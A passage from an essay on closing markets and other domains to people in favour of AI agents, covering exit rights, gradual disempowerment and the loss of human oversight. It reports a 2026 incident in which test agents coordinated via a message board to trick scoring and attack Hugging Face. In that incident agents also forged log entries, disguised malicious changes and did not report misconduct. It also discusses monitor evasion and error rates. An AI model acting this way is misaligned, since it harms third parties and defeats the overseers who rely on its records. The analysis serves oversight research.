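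If 95 per cent of customers agree to close a shop's website to people, the other 5 per cent still lose it, and they may be the people least able to use an agent. An exit right makes it fairer to go ahead without unanimous agreement, because those who object can still get what the domain provides.

In practice, nobody consents to closing a domain, because nobody proposes it. A legislature could give people a chance to consent by requiring the operator to apply for permission to close it once people's share of activity falls below, say, 5 per cent. The operator would then have to show that people had left willingly and could still come back.

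### Trials and expiry dates

From January to July 2006, Stockholm tested a charge for driving into the city. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth during the trial and rose again after it ended. In September, a narrow majority of voters supported the charge, which returned permanently in August 2007. Because the trial ended before the vote, people could compare the city with and without the charge, and the authorities showed that they could remove it. A city that wanted to reserve streets for driverless cars could also run a trial, reopen the streets to human drivers, and then hold a vote.

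Expiry dates are weaker if renewal becomes routine. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 gave the government new surveillance powers, and 16 of its provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. After a short extension, Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. A law that closes a domain could guard against this by stating in advance what evidence would justify renewal, such as fewer deaths on a closed road or better prices in a closed market. It could also require someone other than the operator to collect that evidence.

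An expiry date on a closure is useful only if people can return when it arrives. By then the operator may have deleted the human interface, and companies may have spent heavily on machines that work only without people. A regulator could require the operator to keep the interface running for a small share of activity, and could warn investors that the closure may end. People also need to keep their skills. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, years after it had stopped because of satellite navigation.

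*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people can have meaningful agency without supervising every action, and that the existential danger comes from permanently losing the means to challenge decisions and revise arrangements. By that standard, a closed domain that people know how to reopen is much less worrying than an open one that nobody can change.

### When institutions no longer need people

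A society may keep the legal power to reopen its domains but gradually lose the influence needed to use it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen without any AI trying to take over.

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the systems can't function without human work. About 60 per cent of American GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. A government that needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers has to keep enough of them cooperative.

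If AI does the work instead, this dependence disappears. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to "rentier states", which rely less on taxing their citizens because they have income such as oil revenue, and tend to give them less attention. People also have less deliberate influence, since a strike achieves little if the employer doesn't need the strikers. Problems then spread between systems. Companies that profit from replacing people can use their money to shape laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people.

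Kulveit and colleagues also cite a scenario from Critch and Russell that resembles a network of agent-only markets. Companies automate their work to become faster, then prefer to deal with other fully automated companies for the same reason. Eventually they form a "production web" that buys from and sells to itself and has no commercial reason to look after people.

Kulveit and colleagues consider restricting AI's participation in markets, along with other remedies such as compulsory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue. They expect such limits to be mostly "stopgaps". The more valuable the activity a rule prevents, the more companies gain by evading the rule, and countries that keep it may fall behind those that don't.

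The main reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that everyone would lose power. Even if wages disappeared, capital owners would still receive income, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. If the AI did what its owners wanted, a few people would probably become very powerful. The post's rough guess is that this outcome, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, is ten times as likely as all of humanity losing power to technically aligned AI.

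In *Also very rough response*, Kulveit answers that property and taxes both depend on the state, so people would rely on it even more. Formal power can also remain after real control is gone. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the monarch's name, but the monarch no longer decides how to spend it. A commenter objects that this example shows the opposite, because British kings gave up their power after rebellions, an execution and the threat of more violence. The objection is good but not very reassuring, since the rebels could fight and the kings' armies consisted of people.

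People who own no capital are shut out whether power has passed to AI or to a few shareholders, and they need an exit right in either case.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be very good for people, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing could be a serious mistake. That is a reason to let people delegate as much as they like. It would also be a reason to make delegation irreversible if we were sure the AI was aligned and would stay aligned, but nobody can be sure of that yet. The post adds that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond. That requires people to still be able to respond once they notice the problem, which is a reason to use trials and expiry dates.

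Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios in which society drifts gradually towards catastrophe leave out serious resistance. These scenarios include feedback that makes the risks worse but none that slows them down. History makes such passivity seem unlikely, and people may well organise against a closure they dislike. But Jedlička's objection is strongest while people still have something to withhold, such as their labour, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that they will lose this leverage.

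Law might protect people even if nobody needs them, but only if the penalty for breaking it is large enough. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) finds that contracts and property rights hold only while a powerful AI gains more from continued trade than from breaking the rules. Institutions can also penalize violations, but the penalty has to stay large compared with what the AI can produce. The same is true for companies. New York's $1,000 fine for refusing cash might matter to a café, but a large marketplace could treat it as a minor expense. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover for violating people's rights, so the maximum penalty grows with the company. The penalty for violating an exit right in a closed domain should also grow with the size of the violator.

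If Kulveit and colleagues are right, many closures that each look reasonable could together make humanity unnecessary, even though closing a single market, such as one for second-hand books, would not. An authority that reviews closures one at a time could miss this danger, so it would also need to track how many essential goods people can still get without an agent.

### Whether exit rights defeat the purpose

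Most exit rights don't bring back the delays that closure was meant to remove, because they don't make one agent wait while another's owner thinks. A stop command affects only commitments that the agent hasn't made yet, and the market can check for it automatically before each trade, much as a card network checks for stolen cards. Human review comes after a decision, and a parallel channel operates outside the domain.

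A general right to undo completed trades would be much more disruptive. Suppose ten trades depend on one another and each buyer has a 2 per cent chance of cancelling. The chance that nobody cancels is:

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

Nearly one chain in five would therefore break, and every seller would have to allow for that risk. It is usually better to leave the trade in place and compensate whoever lost out. The market could still reverse a theft, or a sale that nobody else has relied on yet.

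Many people leaving at once could also cause trouble, especially if the operator has lent out or invested their deposits. The operator can avoid this by keeping customers' money separate and available. It would lose some interest, but an exit right gives people little protection if it fails whenever many of them try to use it.

The objection is much stronger where people's presence causes the harm. If a city closes a road because human drivers kill people, letting objectors drive on it would defeat the purpose. Their parallel channel has to be something else, such as another road, a bus or a taxi. Similarly, a customer of a cyber-defence service should be free to change providers but not to veto a block during an attack on a shared network.

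Exit rights also cost money, and some operators will spend more on them than they save by closing. If the company with the telephone desk saves $100,000 a year by closing its website but has to spend $120,000 supporting the desk, it should keep the website open. The closure looked profitable only because it left the burden on customers without agents.

Some benefits depend on nearly everyone taking part, since a market with more traders offers more chances of a good match. An operator may fear that easy exit would shrink its market until it no longer works. It can test this by granting full exit rights during a trial, counting how many people leave, and asking them why. If most people stay, the rights have done the market little harm. If people leave because they get better deals elsewhere, the operator should improve the market before asking to close it to people.

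## What oversight is lost when nobody takes part

When people stop taking part in a domain, it loses the oversight they provided without being assigned to. Drivers, for example, report broken traffic lights, and shoppers tell the manager when a till charges someone twice. The operator of a closed domain can appoint overseers, but there will be fewer of them than there were participants, and they will mostly see what its records and alarms show.

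### What participants do besides taking part

People often notice a problem while they are doing something else. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was testing a database when remote logins began to take about half a second longer. He investigated and found that someone had hidden a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool on many Linux computers. Automatic monitors are better than people at spotting a change in something they already measure, such as the number of failed payments, but they are a poor substitute for people when nobody has thought of the right measure. A language model that reads the domain's activity is a closer substitute, because it can comment on things nobody listed in advance.

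Human participants can also refuse requests. A pharmacist may decline to fill a prescription that looks dangerous, even if the paperwork is in order. Developers can train agents to refuse harmful requests too, but agents that share a model are likely to give the same answer, whereas pharmacists decide separately. If the agents used different models, the operator would have to stop owners from passing a refused job from one agent to another until one accepted it.

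Complaints are easier to replace, because most of what customers complain about appears in a market's records. Agents could report late deliveries and false descriptions in a standard form, and the operator could publish the totals. Owners can still complain about their results, but only if they know something is wrong, and Project Deal suggests they often won't.

Employees' reports of wrongdoing are harder to replace. In *Occupational Fraud 2024*, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners analysed 1,921 cases of fraud at work. Tips exposed 43 per cent of them and external audits only 3 per cent, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Agents can also report fraud. In tests that Anthropic described in 2025, Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed the authorities about fraud at an invented company when it had evidence, access to email and an instruction to act boldly. But a company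 can instruct its agents not to report fraud, and can replace any that do. A regulator could require a reporting channel that owners can't switch off, then plant fake frauds to test whether agents use it.

People also supply a standard of comparison. Waymo's safety record can be compared with that of people driving on the same streets. If a city banned human drivers, it would have to compare driverless cars with people who drove years earlier, in older cars and different traffic. An agent market could check whether agents were still getting good prices by paying a few people to make test purchases through its parallel channel. The comparison would be less useful if sellers kept their best offers for agents or if few people still knew how to bargain.

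Human participants carry legal responsibility. A trader who takes part in a fraud risks a fine, a ban or prison, and so has a personal reason to stop. An agent faces none of these penalties. Tomašev and colleagues describe a "problem of many hands", in which so many agents contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any of them accountable. The law can instead make a person answer for the whole domain. Since 2016, for example, Britain has required banks to name the senior managers responsible for particular parts of the business, and regulators can penalise a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach.

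Naming someone as responsible for a system works only if that person can control what it does. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but prosecutors did not charge Uber, which had designed the driver's job and disabled the car's built-in emergency braking.

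### The empty trading floor

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) created a natural experiment in removing people from a market when it closed its trading floor on 23 March 2020 because of Covid-19. Electronic trading continued. The people who left were mainly floor brokers, who handle orders for clients, and designated market makers, who are obliged to maintain orderly trading in particular shares.

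Ringgenberg, Brogaard and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, compared NYSE shares before and after the floor closure with similar shares on Nasdaq, which has no floor. Their difference-in-differences method subtracts the change on Nasdaq from the change on the NYSE. If pricing errors had risen by 12 per cent on the NYSE and 8 per cent on Nasdaq, for example, the method would attribute four percentage points to the closure and the rest to whatever affected both markets.

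The closure made trading worse. The spread, which is the gap between the prices for buying and selling a share, widened on the NYSE relative to Nasdaq. Pricing errors rose by 2 to 6 per cent, according to the University at Buffalo (2023), where Roesch works. At that rate, an error of ten cents would become 10.2 to 10.6 cents. The increase is tiny on a single share, but investors trade billions of shares on the exchange.

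The NYSE trading floor reopened in stages, which helped the researchers study why the floor mattered. According to SIFMA's *The NYSE Trading Floor Reopened*, about 80 brokers, a quarter of the total, returned on 26 May, and some of the market makers returned on 17 June. Ringgenberg and colleagues conclude that people meeting in person pass on valuable information that algorithms lack. Roesch adds that clients can give a broker some latitude in carrying out an order. Clients could give an agent similar latitude, but it would need another way to get the information that people share in person.

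Closing the floor was only a small step towards closing the market to people. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020), about 80 per cent of NYSE volume was already electronic before the closure. People elsewhere could still send orders. The Federal Reserve also announced large emergency measures on the day the floor closed. If those measures affected the banks and manufacturers on the NYSE differently from the technology companies on Nasdaq, some of the difference found between the two exchanges would be due to the measures rather than the closure.

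Hu and Murphy (2020), in *Vestigial Tails?*, found that one part of the market, the closing auction, improved without the floor. Both exchanges use this auction to set each share's closing price. On the NYSE, ordinary orders had to arrive by 3.50 p.m., but floor brokers could enter or change theirs until ten seconds before 4 p.m. The exchange publishes estimates of the result while the auction is still open. During the closure, the volume it reported at 3.55 p.m. rose from 56 to 84 per cent of the final volume, and the estimated price was about 31 per cent closer to the final price. Both changes disappeared when the floor reopened.

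Some of that improvement was almost automatic, because an estimate is bound to be more accurate when nobody can add late orders. But the published version of *Vestigial Tails?* also found that price changes in the closing auction were more likely to reverse on the NYSE than on Nasdaq, a sign that NYSE closing prices were less accurate. It attributes the difference to large last-minute imbalances between buying and selling, and evidence from the floor closure supports that explanation.

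The two studies conflict over auctions. An earlier abstract of the floor study, reproduced in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*, found the most damage in the opening and closing auctions. The published abstract no longer singles them out. The NYSE's *DMMs Return to the Floor (and to Auctions)* (2021) argues that people add judgement to especially complex auctions, but the exchange has a financial interest in saying so. Hu and Murphy estimate that the exchange earned an extra $52 million to $101 million in 2018 from fees on floor brokers' late orders.

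Closing the trading floor removed both the brokers and their privilege of placing late orders. An exchange could end the privilege but keep the brokers, which might improve the auction without losing the information they exchange during the day. The operator of any domain shared by people and AI agents could likewise check whether a problem comes from the people or from a rule that favours them. The trading data can't show whether misconduct became harder to detect while the floor was empty.

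### The message board at OpenAI

A case from July 2026 provides much better evidence on misconduct. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent tries to exploit a particular software flaw. It had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone, but some discussed tasks with one another. Some of the tasks appear to have been impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed.

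The agents shared an internal store of software packages, and some found that they could leave messages in it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most were trying to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could trick it.

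The agents had some of the habits that make human participants useful, but they rarely used them to stop the attack. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined it. An automated search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a person about the misconduct, and none did. Some reasoned that reporting it wasn't their task, and others that they had no way to report it.

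The agents also had rules for restraining one another. When one agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. Another agent announced a riskier plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. None of them answered in time, so it went ahead.

People at OpenAI saw signs of trouble well before they understood them. OpenAI's technical report gives these dates:

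| Date in 2026 | What people saw and did |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team observes message-board activity and forbidden internet access during training |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to a message board, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of the software store, and take it offline |
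| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 19 July | Another alert leads to a new investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face attack and begins to contain them |

Hugging Face had shut the agents out by 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

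People noticed the message boards twice before the attack, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp their significance, so the absence of human participants was not the only problem. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Still, ordinary users might have made the problem harder to overlook. METR estimates that, excluding the messages themselves, less than 5 per cent of the entries in that part of the store looked like normal use. An engineer who relied on it every day would probably have complained about the clutter, and kept complaining after the first alert was closed.

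### How well people oversee machines

Like the staff who let the test continue, people often oversee machines badly. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over if it fails. But even a highly motivated person can't watch a display closely for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it, and less happens when the machine is more reliable.

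Bainbridge also pointed out that operators lose the skill they need to take over. They have to step in when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than routine work, yet they get less practice than before. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues suggests that this loss of skill can happen quickly. It covered four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, during colonoscopies. Before the introduction, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients. A few months later, the rate in examinations without AI had fallen to 22.4 per cent. The clinics did not assign patients at random, so some of the fall may have had other causes. But these doctors were still performing colonoscopies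 regularly, whereas people shut out of a domain would get no practice.

Legal requirements for human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and compared them with research on how people use algorithms. People often follow bad advice from algorithms and override good advice, and explanations of the algorithm don't reliably help. Green argues that such policies help governments justify adopting flawed algorithms and shift blame to the staff who use them. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed oversight works, then submit both to public review.

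Coding agents provide newer evidence about approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many of them. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless.

Many users stop approving individual steps as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving everything to watching for trouble, which may be a better use of their attention. But people can only watch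 this way at a speed they can follow, and an agent-only market usually runs faster.

### Logs, AI monitors and samples

If people can't watch everything as it happens, an operator can record it and review it later. Records were very useful in the OpenAI case, where METR had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and could trace nearly every message to the agent that sent it. Outsiders without the transcripts had underestimated what happened. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators recalls thinking that reports of agents leaving each other notes might be garbled.

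Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because its computer had been reset, and METR estimates that it had a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board. Some agents also made the log show one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contained such false entries. The ones METR found were all small, obvious tests, but it can't rule out better forgeries. An operator should therefore keep its log on a system that agents can't reach, and record what the computer does as well as what the agent asks it to do.

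A complete log is also too long for people to read. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes more than 50 hours to read at 238 words a minute. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of AI processing to search the material, producing over a thousand pages of analysis.

The AI analysts were fast but unreliable. One left a lot of data out of a draft chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they studied. One failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's software as a routine one. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack. METR found no sign that the analysts had lied, but isn't confident that it would have noticed.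 An operator could reduce this risk by using a different company's model to monitor its agents.

AI monitors that act during a task could prevent some of the damage. OpenAI's "auto-review" system uses a second model to check risky actions before they happen. OpenAI ran preliminary tests of the system on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. This is encouraging, but the company was testing its own tool on an attack it already understood.

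Anthropic published error rates for a similar monitor in March 2026. It wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In the marketplace with no checkout page for people, which handled about 4,400 transactions a day, a 0.4 per cent rate would produce about 18 false alarms a day, which one person could check. The missed cases are a bigger problem because nobody would know to look for them.

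Trained overseers can find some missed cases by checking a random sample. If a fraction f of cases has a fault, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose OpenAI had launched 100,000 agents, of which the 1,200 on the message board made up 1.2 per cent. A random sample of 250 transcripts would have had about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of theirs. The overseer would still have had to find the messages in a very long transcript, probably with AI help. Sampling is much less likely to catch rare faults. If one case in 100,000 is fraudulent, a sample of 250 has only a 0.25 per cent chance of including it.

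People who check a sample of a monitor's decisions can also find where it is unreliable. *When Agents Talk* used an AI classifier to sort 228,684 Moltbook posts, and the classifier labelled 18.28 per cent of them harmful. Specialists who checked about 400 posts found it reliable on harmless, abusive and malicious posts, but disagreed with it most often about manipulative ones. Of the 41,793 posts it labelled harmful, 29,449 were in the manipulative category, so the 18.28 per cent figure depends heavily on the classifier's least reliable judgements. The count of 3,378 malicious posts is better supported, because a security specialist separately reviewed posts in that category.

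These methods work best together, with an AI monitor reading everything and people investigating what it flags and checking a random sample of what it lets through. Someone outside the operator also needs access to the records, since an operator may prefer not to publicise its failures. METR has called on AI companies to log agents' misbehaviour systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst cases or at least review the findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

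### Where people should remain

Researchers disagree about how much control people should keep. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face argue that the risks to people grow as they hand over more control. The most autonomous agent on their scale can write and run its own code without human constraints. They favour agents that leave some control with people, and cite a false warning in 1980 that Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People averted disaster by checking the warning against other systems.

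Their argument doesn't rule out every closed domain. An agent that can only bid for second-hand books, within a budget and with an owner who can stop it, is far from the top of their scale, even if people aren't allowed to bid. The argument would apply much more clearly to the message board, because its agents wrote new tools, gave one another assignments and pursued aims that no principal had set.

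Tomašev and colleagues would move people to the domain's boundary, and expect the main human role in an economy of agents to be "orchestration and verification". But a person there may see only results that look harmless. Two sellers' agents could collude for months while each payment looked like an ordinary purchase.

Sceptics argue that human presence is mostly ceremonial. The Amsterdam court that examined Uber's dismissals found something close to this, and Green's research suggests it is common. The sceptics are right about a person who approves hundreds of routine actions an hour, since removing that person may lose little except someone to blame. Their case is weaker for people who have time to investigate and the authority to stop the system. It is weaker still for participants, who don't need to catch every fault. If one fraud in ten comes to light because a participant found it odd,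 that is well worth having, even though such a low rate would be unacceptable for an official monitor.

Before an operator removes people from a domain, it should find out what they contribute to oversight. It could review a year of incidents and record who discovered each one and how. If customer complaints exposed most of them, an AI monitor would need to find those same incidents in the old records before it could replace the customers.

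### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which providers must design so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These include many systems for hiring staff, deciding who gets credit, and managing the safety of road traffic or electricity supplies. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the context and how autonomous the system is.

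The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for signs of malfunction and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse that output and stop the system safely. The article also requires that they can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, but awareness alone may not do much to prevent it. Article 26 adds that organisations using such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

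The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control. Separate checks are sensible, but two people who trust the machine could still make the same mistake.

Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to delay it until 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

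Article 14 requires overseers but not human participants. A company could run a job market in which people can apply only through agents and agents make every selection, provided that trained people could understand the selections, overrule them and stop the system. A market where agents trade second-hand furniture would probably fall outside the high-risk category, so Article 14 wouldn't require its operator to appoint overseers.
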